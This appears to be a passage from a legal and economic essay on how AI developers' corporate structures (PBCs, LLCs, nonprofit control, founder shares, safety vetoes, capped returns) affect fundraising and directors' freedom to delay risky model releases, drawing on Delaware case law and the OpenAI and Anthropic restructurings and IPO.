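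The loss grows modestly if it recurs in every funding round. After five rounds of the same relative size, the original owners would hold 62% of the firm on familiar terms and 59% on unfamiliar ones. Founders who believed that the structure might prevent a catastrophe could reasonably accept this. A 50% discount would be harder to accept, since the firm in the table would have to sell 16.7% of itself in a single round. These comparisons also assume that the startup can find an investor at all.

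The $1 billion is a transfer from one group of owners to another, so the public loses nothing directly. The public loses only if the company ends up with too little money or talent to do useful work, or if a less careful rival takes its place. Weiss's test of whether a structure destroys more value than it protects should therefore count abandoned projects and lost staff as losses to society, but not every fall in a share price.

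### OpenAI's complaint about its own structure

The most direct account of these costs comes from OpenAI, which had tried a novel structure. In December 2024 it wrote that investors wanted to back it but, at the scale it now required, "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". It had received $137 million in cash donations as a nonprofit, and its capped-profit arm had then raised more than $100 million in a first round and $1 billion from Microsoft. According to OpenAI, the structure could raise billions but not the much larger sums it needed next.

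OpenAI was arguing for a change that its leaders wanted, so outsiders had reason to be sceptical. Engadget's *Why OpenAI is trying to untangle its 'bespoke' corporate structure* reports that Michael Dorff, a law professor at UCLA, doubted that capping returns at 100 times the original stake would drive investors away. But investors had also put their preference into a contract. The $6.6 billion funding round of late 2024 came with a deadline for changing the structure, and Engadget reported that the money would turn into debt if the nonprofit still controlled the business by then. That term suggests investors saw the existing structure as more than a minor inconvenience.

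The "bespokeness" of OpenAI's structure included a profit cap, an LLC, a nonprofit in control and a holding company in between. Engadget also found at least 11 Delaware companies registered to OpenAI. Investors might have minded some of these features much more than others.

The October 2025 reorganisation suggests that investors cared more about how much they could earn, and how simply they could calculate it, than about who appointed the directors. The reorganisation removed the caps but left the nonprofit in control. Under the new terms, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, all stockholders share proportionally in any increase in the company's value. The investors had asked for an end to nonprofit control, and they went ahead even though they did not get it.

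OpenAI also described the PBC as a way to raise money on "conventional terms like others in this space". In 2019 it had passed over that form, which was already available in Delaware, and said that no existing structure struck the right balance. Anthropic and other companies then used it, and by 2024 OpenAI could present it to investors as the normal choice. This roughly fits Klausner's theory, which expects a new term to become cheaper as more companies use it.

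### What the record shows about PBCs

Dorff and colleagues counted 707 investments in Delaware PBCs between 2013 and 2019, most of them by venture firms and other typical startup investors. That is equal to about 1.4% of the number of investments venture firms made overall in the same period, which was about 50,000 according to figures Weiss cites.

This count shows that investors were willing to fund PBCs but rarely did. It does not show whether the form put them off, since few founders may have chosen it, or those who did may have worked in industries that venture firms tend to avoid. To measure the cost, a researcher would need to compare the number, size and price of investments in similar companies with and without PBC status. Weiss reports that most explanations for the form's slow spread point to legal uncertainty, and that listed companies often give similar reasons when shareholders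 ask them to convert.

A PBC's share price mostly reflects its business, so the effect of its legal form is hard to isolate. Otherwise share prices could provide a better test, since traders reprice a listed company every day. The insurance startup Lemonade went public as a PBC, and a fall in its shares could have come from bad underwriting as easily as from its legal form. A single company of Anthropic's size does not solve this problem, because there is no matching company with an ordinary legal form to compare it with. The case that PBC status raises the cost of capital therefore rests on plausible theory and a low count of deals.

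### Anthropic's flotation

Whatever its structure cost, Anthropic had no trouble raising money in 2026. In May it raised $65 billion from private investors at a valuation of $965 billion including the new money, selling about 6.7% of the company. For its IPO in November, it planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. Krudy (2026), in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*, reported that it offered 980 million at $83. That price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*.

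CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported that the sale raised a record $81.3 billion, ahead of SpaceX's $75 billion in June, and that the shares rose on their first day of trading. The banks running the sale then used an option to buy more shares, and seven chip and computing companies bought non-voting shares privately. Anthropic put the total at $119.5 billion, of which about $2 billion went to existing shareholders who sold shares.

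| Part of the sale | Shares | Proceeds at $83 a share |
|---|---|---|
| Public offering as first priced | 980 million | $81.3 billion |
| Extra shares under the banks' option | 147 million | $12.2 billion |
| Non-voting shares sold privately | 313 million | $26.0 billion |
| Total | 1,440 million | $119.5 billion |

The buyers knew that trustees without a financial stake would elect most of the board. The sale would have failed if investors refused on principle to fund such companies. The doubters Krudy quoted had other worries. Will Hobbs of the investment firm Brooks Macdonald thought the valuation too high, given the uncertainty about competition and market size, and the fund manager Ken Fisher said that better chances to buy often come long after a flotation.

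But a successful sale cannot rule out a discount. The new shares came to about 7.8% of the company. If the structure had cut Anthropic's valuation by 10%, raising the same money on familiar terms would have taken about 7.1%. Nobody watching the record-breaking sale could have seen the difference.

The private purchases do not necessarily show that investors placed almost no value on voting rights. The seven companies paid the same $83 for shares without votes as the public paid for shares with them, but the public's votes could rarely decide anything, and companies that sell Anthropic chips and computing have reasons to invest besides the return on the shares. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, calculates that $12.5 billion of the money came from Google and AMD under financing arrangements they had already made, so nearly half of the private sale brought forward existing commitments.

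Two days of trading are also weak evidence of how investors will behave in a bad year. The shares closed at $88.91 on 20 November, about 7% above the offer price. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicted that the company would spend its first years on the stock market asking investors for patience while it spent billions of dollars. Investors will face a harder test if the trustees' directors delay a product while the share price is falling and the company needs more cash.

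Weiss responds to Anthropic's success by arguing that the usual rules do not apply to star companies. Investors may accept unusual terms from famous founders for the chance to invest, but the median startup lacks that bargaining power. Weiss compares the early OpenAI team to the 1992 American basketball "Dream Team" and sees a similar appeal in Anthropic's unusually large early rounds.

This is a good argument against requiring novel structures at every AI startup, but a much weaker one against using them at the companies that build the most capable models. Those companies need billions of dollars, so nearly any company that reaches the frontier independently will already be a star. The exception therefore covers most of the companies that pose the greatest danger to outsiders.

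Star power can fade as a company's needs grow, and Weiss thinks this happened at OpenAI. Anthropic's needs also became enormous, but it met them without giving up the Trust. One likely reason is that it never capped its investors' returns. This is only a reasonable guess, since there are just two companies to compare and they differ in many other ways, but it is consistent with what OpenAI's investors accepted in 2025.

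### Founder control has become a standard term

The standard charter has changed too. Klausner's 2006 review of charters from the 1980s and 1990s found that only a small number of newly public companies had shares with unequal votes. Such shares have since become more common. Lichtenberg reports figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 41% of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Among the technology companies that went public that year, 15 of 31 had more than one class.

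Meta and Alphabet helped make the ten-vote founder's share familiar, and SpaceX used the same ten-to-one ratio when it listed in 2026. Alphabet also has a class of shares with no votes. Large investors have fought such arrangements for years but have kept buying the shares, because many of the companies they most want to own are set up this way.

According to Ritter's figures, technology companies that have gone public with multiple share classes since 1980 have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. This does not show that unequal votes caused the difference. Founders of the most promising companies can demand extra votes because investors are competing to buy in, so unequal votes may be more common at companies that would have done well anyway. Three years is also too short to show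 what happens if a brilliant founder becomes stubborn decades later.

A familiar term is not necessarily good for investors either. Klausner and Robert Daines tested three ways that takeover defences in new companies' charters might have raised the value of the firm, and found support for none. The evidence fitted the simpler explanation that managers wanted to keep their jobs. Investors bought the shares anyway. If investors accept a term that mainly protects managers, their acceptance of a trust or a nonprofit parent is not strong evidence that either works well.

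### Does founder control protect a mission?

A founder with most of the votes can refuse to rush a product, turn down a takeover and ignore a hedge fund that wants higher profits. For a company with a safety mission, this control seems to provide the protection that a novel structure is meant to give, through a device that investors already understand. Defenders of the standard charter can therefore fairly question the need for a novel structure.

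However, unequal votes leave the founder's financial interest in place. In the invented release from the case for novelty, a firm worth $1 trillion would gain $5 billion but run a 1 in 1,000 risk of a catastrophe that would wipe it out. A founder with 13% of the shares, enough for control if each carries ten votes, would gain $650 million against an expected loss of $130 million. Both figures are 13% of the totals for all shareholders, so a founder looking only at the money would approve the release, as the other shareholders would.

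If the founder cares about safety, the extra votes let them take precautions largely at other shareholders' expense. A precaution that cost the company $1 billion would cost this founder $130 million, and the other shareholders would pay the remaining $870 million without being able to stop it. But the founder could use the same votes to make them pay most of the cost of a vanity project or a race for prestige against a rival.

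Founders also change their minds, and ordinary multi-class shares do not commit them to anything. xAI gave up its benefit status about a year after adopting it, under the same founder. When a founder dies or leaves, the votes may pass to heirs or lapse, depending on the charter. Trustees can outlast a founder, though they may choose their own successors badly.

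## What directors may do for safety under each legal form

Founders or trustees can choose careful directors, but shareholders may still challenge the directors' decisions. Suppose a company is ready to sell a new model, but its safety team finds that the model sometimes helps users break into computer systems and asks for six months to fix this. The board agrees to wait, though it expects the delay to cost $2 billion in profit. OpenAI and Anthropic chose unusual legal forms partly because they worried that an ordinary board might not be free to make this choice.

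### The delay at an ordinary corporation

On the usual reading of Delaware law, directors of an ordinary corporation may help employees, customers or the public only as a way to make shareholders richer in the long run. The board therefore needs a business reason for the delay, such as the risk that a harmful model could lead to lawsuits, attract regulators, and drive away customers and recruits. If releasing the model now carried a 10% chance of costing the company $30 billion in these ways, waiting would save $3 billion on average, which is more than the $2 billion it costs.

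A judge would not check this calculation. Under the business judgment rule, which the Delaware courts set out in *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a judge presumes that directors acted "on an informed basis, in good faith" and in the honest belief that they were serving the company. The decision stands if the judge can find any rational business purpose for it. A shareholder can defeat the presumption by showing that most of the directors who approved the decision had a personal interest in it, were not fully informed or acted in bad faith. The directors must then prove that the decision was entirely fair.

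The objecting shareholder would probably fail. The directors read the safety team's findings, asked what the delay would cost and stood to gain nothing from it. Weiss explains that the shareholder would have to prove either bad faith (an intention to harm the company or a deliberate neglect of duty) or waste (an utterly irrational decision). A six-month delay to fix a known flaw is not bad faith or waste.

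The board's decision is harder to defend if the delay costs shareholders money on balance. In the hypothetical release from the case for novelty, the expected loss was $50 billion for the public and $1 billion for the owners. If a six-month delay removed that risk at a cost of $2 billion, the owners would end up $1 billion worse off. On the strict reading, directors who believed these figures and still delayed the release would breach their duty.

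A shareholder would struggle to prove that directors had ignored their duty to maximise shareholders' wealth, because the directors could plausibly say that they had feared for the company's reputation. Some scholars cited by Weiss conclude that courts cannot in practice enforce this duty unless directors openly admit to ignoring it.

If directors act mainly to protect the public, recording that reason in the minutes weakens their defence, but falsely telling investors that the reason is commercial may be securities fraud. Weiss mentions the danger of fraud only in passing, but it matters a good deal to a company whose leaders publicly say that safety comes first. Such a company benefits from a legal form that lets directors record their real reasons.

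### How Craigslist's directors lost

The directors in *eBay v. Newmark* did admit their reasons. Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster owned most of Craigslist, a classified advertising website that charged for very few of its listings, and eBay owned a minority. After eBay started a competing service, Newmark and Buckmaster adopted a "poison pill", which makes it ruinously expensive for anyone to buy more than a set amount of a company's shares. eBay could then no longer sell its whole stake to one buyer, only blocks of up to 14.99% of the company. The two men said they wanted to protect Craigslist's culture of public service after their deaths, when eBay might buy shares from their heirs.

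The court cancelled the poison pill. It found that the two men had adopted it to punish eBay for competing, and that a for-profit corporation could not use such a device to defend an openly declared strategy of not maximising shareholders' wealth. The judge wrote that they owed duties to eBay as a shareholder because they had taken its money and the company was a corporation.

This is less alarming for an AI company than it sounds. Directors can use poison pills to keep their own jobs, so courts review the pills more strictly than everyday decisions, and Newmark and Buckmaster had to show that theirs was reasonable. The court did not order Craigslist to charge for more advertisements. It also said that, under the business judgment rule, it would not question rational judgments that charitable gifts, higher wages or a particular corporate culture eventually benefit shareholders.

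On the day they adopted the poison pill, the two directors also staggered the board's elections, so eBay could no longer choose one of the three directors by itself. The court applied the business judgment rule and upheld the change. Delaying a model is an operating decision, so courts would normally review it just as leniently. A board would face legal trouble if it said it didn't care whether shareholders ever benefited, particularly if it also tried to stop them from selling.

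### A sale for cash

Directors have much less freedom when they sell the company. Under the Delaware Supreme Court's 1986 decision in *Revlon*, directors must seek the highest price for shareholders once the company is for sale or its break-up has become inevitable (Terrell 2024, *Revlon in Review*). Revlon's board had favoured one bidder partly to protect holders of the company's notes, and the court ruled that this was no longer a proper aim.

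A board can usually defend the six-month delay by saying that it will benefit shareholders later, but shareholders who sell for cash give up their interest in the company and won't share in any later gains. Suppose one bidder offers $50 billion in cash and plans to release the model at once, while another offers $48 billion and promises to finish the safety work. If both offers are equally certain to go through, the directors of an ordinary corporation must generally take the $50 billion.

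*Revlon* does not require a company to put itself up for sale, and directors who honestly think a bid is too low can refuse it. The rule's scope is also uncertain. Bainbridge argues in *The Geography of Revlon-Land* that the court's image of directors as auctioneers hid serious doctrinal problems. But in a straightforward cash sale, whether an AI company's safety promises are kept depends on the highest bidder's intentions.

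### Why investors in startups rarely sue

Most disagreements over safety at a startup would never reach a judge. Venture investors compete to fund the best founders, and an investor known for suing founders would be offered fewer deals. Weiss cites evidence that these investors hesitate to criticise founders in public, and sometimes in board meetings. Lawsuits usually concern direct financial losses, such as a funding round that nearly wipes out earlier investors or a merger that pays some of them very little. The financial effect of delaying one product for safety is much harder to estimate.

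A startup can also ask new investors to promise not to sue over its safety decisions. Startups already use such promises to stop investors from challenging the board's approval of a sale. In 2023, Delaware's specialist business court, the Court of Chancery, accepted that they can be valid. The promise must be reasonable and cover a specific kind of decision. It cannot protect directors who intentionally breach their duty of loyalty, so it would not help a board that deliberately sacrificed shareholders' money to benefit the public.

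These restraints weaken once a company lists on a stock exchange, as Anthropic and xAI's parent SpaceX did in 2026. A pension fund or an individual who holds public shares doesn't need founders to like them, and lawyers may bring the case hoping for a fee. In *Dollens v. Goosehead Insurance, Inc*, a dispute over control of a listed insurance broker, Laster (2026) awarded the shareholder's lawyers $950,000, out of which they could pay the shareholder $5,000. After listing, careful directors depend more on the business judgment rule and less on investors' reluctance to sue.

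### The three-way balance in a PBC

If the company that delays its model is a public benefit corporation (PBC), its directors do not need to justify the delay as good for shareholders. Section 365, in the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, requires them to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of the people affected and the stated public benefit, but does not rank the three. The board could record that it waited mainly to protect strangers from cyberattacks, and that it considered the $2 billion cost and judged the delay worth it.

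Judges must then review the decision leniently. Directors satisfy their duties if they are informed and disinterested, unless the decision is one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning shares in the company does not by itself make a director conflicted. This standard is very close to the business judgment rule. The main difference is that directors no longer have to connect the delay to eventual profit.

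The same leniency would protect a PBC board that refused the six-month delay and released the model immediately. The board would only need to show that it had considered the danger and thought the benefits greater. Under Section 365, directors also owe no duty to members of the public on account of their interest in the stated benefit. If criminals used the model to steal a hospital's records, the hospital could not sue the directors for balancing interests badly, though it might have an ordinary damages claim against the company.

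Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing requirement. Under section 367, those suing must own, individually or together, at least 2% of the company's shares or, if the company is listed, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. For the largest AI companies, 2% would be worth far more than $2 million, so listing would greatly reduce the stake needed to sue.

| Anthropic's position | Value of the company | Smallest stake that can sue |
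|---|---|---|
| Private, May 2026 | $965 billion | $19.3 billion |
| Listed, November 2026 | $1.5 trillion | $2 million |

At the offer price of $83, $2 million bought about 24,100 shares, which a small pension fund or a group of worried individuals could afford. A shareholder who thought the board too cautious would need the same stake to claim that it had given profit too little weight. OpenAI Group is still private, so its shareholders need at least 2% to sue. *The Punctilio of Humanity* (Latsonas, 2026) puts Microsoft's stake at roughly 27% and that of staff and other investors at 47%, which leaves about 26% for the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation could therefore sue, but it has less need to because it can replace the directors.

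Directors who lose such a case might not have to pay damages. Delaware lets a charter excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. Under section 365, a failure to balance properly by a director without a conflict counts as neither disloyalty nor bad faith, unless the charter provides otherwise. A PBC could therefore write a stricter rule into its charter, and its directors could then owe damages for getting the balance wrong.

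A PBC must also report to its shareholders at least every two years on how well it has promoted its public benefit. The report has to include the board's objectives, its standards for measuring progress and the facts about how well the company has met those objectives. The board sets the standards and need not publish the report, although the charter can require publication or certification by an outside party. For an AI developer, an outside certifier with access to test results would probably do more for safety than the duty to balance.

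Nobody has yet tested how much a court would demand of directors. Weiss knows of no reported Delaware case in which shareholders tried to enforce a PBC's mission, and Latsonas writes that the state's courts have not defined the balance directors must strike.

### What a PBC could have done at Twitter

Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022 shows where the PBC form could matter. Twitter was an ordinary Delaware corporation. Its board adopted a poison pill against Musk, then agreed in April to sell for $54.20 a share in cash, about $44 billion in all. That was 38% above the share price before Musk's large holding became public. Musk had said the company should moderate speech much less, and many employees and users feared the result.

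Under *Revlon*, the board had little room to weigh those fears against the price once it had decided on a cash sale. It had even less in July, when Musk tried to withdraw, because Twitter's shares had fallen to about $33 and losing the deal would have cost shareholders about $21 a share. Twitter sued to make him complete the purchase, and the sale closed in October.

A PBC board would have had other choices. In April it could have taken a lower offer from a buyer who promised to protect users, or turned down both offers. In July it could have negotiated a payment from Musk and abandoned the deal, reasoning that the change of owner would do more harm than the money was worth. Section 365 makes no exception for sales, so a PBC's directors would apparently continue to balance the three interests even in an auction, though no Delaware court has confirmed this.

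The PBC form would have permitted these decisions but not required them. As directors of a PBC, Twitter's board could still have accepted the same $54.20 a share and said that it had balanced the relevant interests. A PBC's shareholders can also vote down a merger that the board recommends, or elect directors who favour a sale that the old board refused. The form would thus give an AI company's directors better protection against a rich buyer with reckless plans, but only if the people who elect the board also want to resist.

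### Rewritten duties, and no shareholders at all

An LLC allows much larger changes. Under Delaware's *Limited Liability Company Act*, the owners' agreement can expand, restrict or remove the managers' duties. For the delayed model, the agreement could require managers to put safety first whatever it cost investors. It could also free them from any duty to investors, and a complaint about the $2 billion would then have almost no legal basis.

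OpenAI used this freedom when its for-profit arm was an LLC. Weiss quotes its 2019 promise that the mission "always comes first", even if investors and employees lost some or all of their stake. This is a stronger commitment than a PBC's duty to balance competing interests, because it gives the mission priority.

The agreement cannot remove the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing, which bars each party from exploiting gaps in the contract to cheat the other. Managers could still be liable if they claimed to be delaying a model for safety but really wanted to help a rival firm they owned. They would not be liable for an honest delay that the agreement allowed.

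The same flexibility can make an LLC worse for the public. If the agreement eliminates managers' duties, nobody can invoke those duties against a manager who releases a dangerous model. An agreement that puts safety first protects outsiders only as long as the people who can amend it keep that clause and someone with the right to enforce it is willing to do so.

A nonprofit has no shareholders to object to lost profit. Under OpenAI's original charter, which Latsonas quotes, the organisation's property was "irrevocably dedicated" to its purposes, and no private person could receive its earnings. A nonprofit's directors would ask whether a six-month delay served the mission. They might still release the model, since $2 billion could pay for a lot of safety research, but they could not release it to enrich investors.

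Of the four legal forms, the nonprofit is the only one whose board the law bars from putting private profit ahead of its mission even without a special clause. Enforcement is the weak point, because donors and intended beneficiaries usually cannot sue and the task falls largely to state attorneys general.

### Freedom to be careful, and freedom not to be

Weiss concludes that because courts are lenient, safety-minded directors at an ordinary corporation already have most of the protection they need. This is convincing for a decision like the six-month delay, since directors can nearly always give a business reason and judges rarely question it. It is less convincing for a cash sale, or for directors who want to say openly that they are putting the public first. No court has yet ruled on a board that delayed an AI model, so Weiss's case rests on legal doctrine and investors' habits.

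However, the business judgment rule also protects careless companies. Suppose the board reads the same warning, thinks about it for an afternoon and releases the model the next day to beat a competitor. A shareholder who sued would face the same presumption of good faith, unless the board knew it was breaking the law. If the aim is to protect outsiders, allowing directors to be careful isn't enough, and someone must be able to object when they are not.

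*Not For Private Gain*, an open letter from critics of OpenAI's restructuring, called a PBC's duty to its public benefit "toothless in practice". Latsonas expects that until courts define how PBCs must balance shareholders' interests with other interests, PBCs will enjoy a good reputation while continuing to put shareholders first. Greg Curtis, who runs the nonprofit that owns most of the clothing company Patagonia, told Latsonas that the form could become "greenwashing". Patagonia is itself a PBC, so Curtis has no obvious reason to criticize the form.

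Weiss accepts that the duty is weak but disagrees with the letter's signers about the remedy. The signers wanted OpenAI's nonprofit to keep full control, with an attorney general overseeing it. Weiss replies that private companies routinely write their own rules about who can block which decisions, so an ordinary corporation could give safety-minded overseers a veto. If that works, the label "PBC" matters less than the powers a company gives to people outside its management.

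### Safety powers that fit a standard charter

A company can add several of these safeguards and remain an ordinary corporation. Courts have tested some of them much more than others.

| Safeguard | What it could do about the unfinished model | Record in Delaware courts by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Veto in the charter | Block the release until the holder agrees | The Supreme Court has reasoned that broad vetoes can validly go in a charter, but no court has ruled on a safety veto |
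| Veto in a shareholder agreement | Block it by contract | No ruling yet under the 2024 statute that allows such agreements |
| Board safety committee | Review the tests and advise or decide | No ruling on an AI committee, but courts have counted the lack of a safety committee against directors |
| Duty to monitor | Make sure that warnings reach the board | Tested many times, and plaintiffs seldom win |

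The charter veto is the most familiar of these to investors. Startups' charters have long let investors block decisions that would otherwise belong to the board, such as paying a dividend. To protect safety in the same way, a company could issue a single special share to a research foundation and amend its charter to bar the release of any model above a stated level of risk without the foundation's consent.

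With such a veto in place, the careless board could no longer release the model simply because no court would stop it. The directors would have to persuade the foundation, which would gain nothing from the release. The veto would not make the company spend more on safety research, however, and the foundation would need enough access and expertise to judge the model. The company would also have to define clearly the level of risk that triggers the veto, or its managers and the foundation would argue over whether it applied.

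### Vetoes by contract, and the Moelis decision

Changing a charter normally requires a shareholder vote, so some companies put vetoes in a separate contract instead. In February 2024 the Court of Chancery ruled that many such vetoes were void. Moelis & Company, an investment bank, had agreed when it went public to get its founder Ken Moelis's approval before taking eighteen kinds of action. The judge held that this violated section 141(a), which gives the board the power to run the company.

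The state legislature responded within months by adding section 122(18) to Delaware's General Corporation Law. A corporation may now promise a current or future shareholder that it will not take certain actions, or will take them only with the consent of "1 or more persons or bodies". The wording seems to include people who own no shares. An AI company could therefore promise one shareholder that it would not release a powerful model until an independent testing laboratory approved it. The promise must not conflict with the charter, and it must be one that the charter could lawfully contain.

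The Delaware Supreme Court reversed the *Moelis* ruling on 20 January 2026, but on a narrower ground than many companies had hoped. Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Ruling in Moelis* (2026) explains that the shareholder sued nearly ten years after the agreement, which was too late under laches, the doctrine that bars claims after an unreasonable delay. The court did not decide whether the promises were valid or rule on the substance of section 122(18).

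To reach that result, the court had to decide whether the promises, if unlawful, were void or voidable. *Moelis & Co. v. W. Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund* (O'Connell and Lagoumis, 2026) explains that nothing can rescue a void act, while a company can ratify a voidable one or defend it by arguing that the challenger waited too long. The court asked whether the company could have achieved the same thing by any lawful means. It could have put all the vetoes in its charter, so the promises were at worst voidable.

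This reasoning is good evidence that the charter is a sound place for a safety veto, and it implies that a veto in a contract becomes harder to attack over time. But it does not settle whether directors must honour the contract at a particular moment. Weiss warns that their fiduciary duties might forbid them to sign such an agreement, or even require them to break it and pay compensation. If the board of an ordinary corporation thought that a safety veto was about to ruin the shareholders, it would have an argument for releasing the model anyway.

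The foundation might then have a right but no useful remedy. Section 122(18) leaves remedies to the law that governs the contract. A disinterested overseer loses no money when the company breaks its promise, so it could claim little in damages. It would need to get a court order blocking the release before the model was out.

The *Goosehead* settlement, which Laster approved in June 2026, shows how a veto can become weaker. The founders of the insurance broker Goosehead had vetoes over mergers, large share issues and senior appointments for as long as they held 10% of the shares, and they kept these vetoes after selling enough shares to lose their majority. In 2022 the company appointed the thirty-year-old son of two of the founders as chief financial officer. Its shares fell more than 21% in a day, and a shareholder sued.

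The settlement removed the founders' veto over hiring and dismissing senior officers. It also let the board override the remaining vetoes if it reasonably determined that its fiduciary duties required this. Investors might well demand the same exception to a safety veto. At an ordinary corporation, where those duties run to shareholders, the exception would favour a profitable release. At a PBC, the duties would require the three-way balance, so directors would find it harder to claim that they were compelled to release the model. A contractual veto therefore probably works better in a PBC than in an ordinary corporation, a practical advantage that Weiss does not stress.

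### Safety committees and the duty to monitor

A board can use its ordinary powers to create a safety committee without shareholder approval. It could require managers to give the committee the results of dangerous-capability tests and could authorize the committee to postpone a release. OpenAI already has a safety committee, and Fan and Nguyen want the law to require one at every AI startup. The full board can usually change a voluntary committee's members or abolish it, but a company could prevent this by protecting the committee in its charter. Promising a shareholder seats on the committee by contract would be legally riskier, because the lower court in *Moelis* struck down such a promise and the Supreme Court did not address it.

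Delaware law already gives directors a reason to set up a committee of this kind. In *Caremark* (1996), the Court of Chancery said that directors must try in good faith to ensure the company has a reporting system that brings serious problems to their attention. They can be personally liable if they set up no such system, or if they have one and knowingly ignore its warnings. Because either failure counts as disloyalty, a charter cannot excuse them from paying damages. The duty to monitor is stricter in this respect than a PBC director's duty to balance.

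Plaintiffs rarely win these cases, but courts have let some proceed when shareholders alleged that the board failed to oversee safety. After contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries killed three people in 2015, a shareholder alleged that the board had no committee for food safety and no regular process for hearing about it. The Delaware Supreme Court allowed the case to proceed in 2019. In 2021, the Court of Chancery allowed a suit against Boeing's directors to proceed over two crashes that had killed 346 people. Boeing's board had not made any committee responsible for aircraft safety. The case settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid.

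Like these companies, AI developers have one product whose safety is central to the business. If their directors never asked for test results and a model then caused deaths, a court might treat them like Blue Bell's board. The board that delayed its model would not be liable, because it acted on the safety team's warning. A board that received the warning and released the model anyway would probably also avoid liability, as long as it broke no law, because *Caremark* requires directors to monitor risks but lets them decide how to respond.

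Directors' duty to monitor the company is strongest where it must obey specific safety laws, as food makers and aircraft manufacturers must. Directors may not knowingly let a company break the law, however profitable that would be. Courts have been much less willing to hold directors liable for misjudging business risks. In 2009 the Court of Chancery dismissed claims that Citigroup's directors had failed to monitor the bank's exposure to risky mortgages.

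Few specific rules have applied to AI developers, but California's SB 53 now gives directors of the largest ones specific legal requirements to monitor. If Congress passed the MONITOR Act, a board that knowingly let its company release a model without the required approval would breach its duty of loyalty, even at an ordinary Delaware corporation.

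## Capping what investors can earn

A company's owners still profit from every extra dollar it makes, even if it has a safety veto or a careful board. In 2019 OpenAI tried to limit that profit by capping what investors and employees could receive.

### How the 2019 rule worked

Under a cap, an investor receives what their stake would otherwise be worth, up to an agreed multiple of the sum they put in. The nonprofit receives anything above that limit. An investor who put in $10 million at a cap of 100 times can receive at most $1 billion.

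| Value of the stake without a cap | Investor receives | Nonprofit receives |
|---|---|---|
| $400 million | $400 million | Nothing |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | Nothing |
| $1.5 billion | $1 billion | $500 million |
| $20 billion | $1 billion | $19 billion |

Below $1 billion the cap does nothing, and above it the investor gains nothing more.

OpenAI agreed in advance with each investor to cap returns at a multiple of the investment. It set the first-round cap at 100 times, citing the risks those investors were taking, and expected lower multiples in later rounds (OpenAI, 2019). Directors with a financial stake could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including decisions about payouts.

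OpenAI capped returns so that most of the value it created would benefit everyone. According to a later explanation that Weiss quotes, it also wanted the cap to influence how investors and employees behaved while the company was making money, so that they would balance "commerciality with safety and sustainability".

### Does a cap weaken the profit motive?

The second aim assumes that most people will give up some money to protect the public, but only up to a point. If they stand to gain less, they should be less tempted to oppose a costly precaution. Weiss replies that this works only if investors care mainly about the payout on their shares and have no other way to profit.

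Many of the biggest investors in AI can benefit from their investments in ways other than direct financial returns. Deals that included corporate investors supplied 89.7% of the money that went into generative AI startups in 2023, according to figures Weiss cites. These investors often want early access to technology, or customers for their own products. In a survey of 79 corporate venture funds, only 11% put financial goals ahead of strategic ones.

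Microsoft can earn money from OpenAI in several ways besides its shares. When it first invested in 2019, it said it would become OpenAI's preferred partner for selling any technology short of artificial general intelligence, Fortune (2019) reported. In 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. OpenAI also pays Microsoft a percentage of its revenue through 2030, according to a Reuters report in China Daily (2026). Fahrutdinov reports that the two companies have since limited those payments to $38 billion in total, nearly three times the $13 billion Microsoft invested. A cap on the return from shares doesn't limit payments like these unless the contract counts them toward the cap.

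But Microsoft also cared about its financial return. In January 2023 its managers told its board that the OpenAI agreement set a target return of $92 billion, California Insider reported from the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The survey of venture funds may not apply to a company with $13 billion at stake. Weiss is right that a cap doesn't affect strategic motives, but it could still have weakened Microsoft's financial motive.

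### When the cap is too high to matter

A cap on returns has no effect if investors don't expect to reach it. On the day OpenAI announced its cap in 2019, TechCrunch reported worries that the company might end up no different from other AI startups. Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI that if a cap is "super high", the company is "really a for-profit at that point", according to Fortune (2026). Musk also owned a competitor, but his point holds for most startups, because their returns would never reach such a high cap.

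Suppose an investor paid $10 million for 1% of a company worth $1 billion, and later share sales diluted this stake to 0.5%. The investor would reach the $1 billion limit only if the company became worth $200 billion, a valuation very few startups achieve.

OpenAI was valued at about $500 billion in October 2025. At that valuation, the hypothetical investor's stake would have been worth $2.5 billion, of which $1.5 billion would have belonged to the nonprofit under the cap. The investors who pressed OpenAI to remove the caps presumably also expected them to matter, as Weiss acknowledges.

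### Useful risks and reckless ones

A cap low enough to matter can have an unwelcome effect. Weiss imagines a startup worth $100 million with two equal shareholders, each of whom can veto safety decisions. Its managers propose a safety feature that is equally likely to raise the company's value to $120 million, by preventing lawsuits, or lower it to $90 million, by costing more than it saves. The company gains $5 million on average, so a shareholder without a cap can expect to gain $2.5 million and approves the feature. The other shareholder's returns are capped, and whether they approve it depends on the level of the cap.

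| Limit on the shareholder's payout | Payout without the feature | If the feature loses money | If it makes money | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $5 million | $5 million | $5 million | None |
| $50 million | $50 million | $45 million | $50 million | $2.5 million loss |
| $500 million | $50 million | $45 million | $60 million | $2.5 million gain |

With a limit of $50 million, the shareholder bears half of any loss and gets none of the gain, so only concern for the public would persuade them to support a feature that is good for both the company and the public.

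For the same reason, a cap also discourages reckless decisions, as OpenAI's founders intended. In the hypothetical release from the case for novelty, a firm worth $1 trillion could gain $5 billion at a 1 in 1,000 risk of losing everything. Someone who owned half the firm without a cap would come out $2 billion ahead on average. With their payout capped at $500 billion, they would gain nothing if the release succeeded and lose $500 million on average, so they would oppose it.

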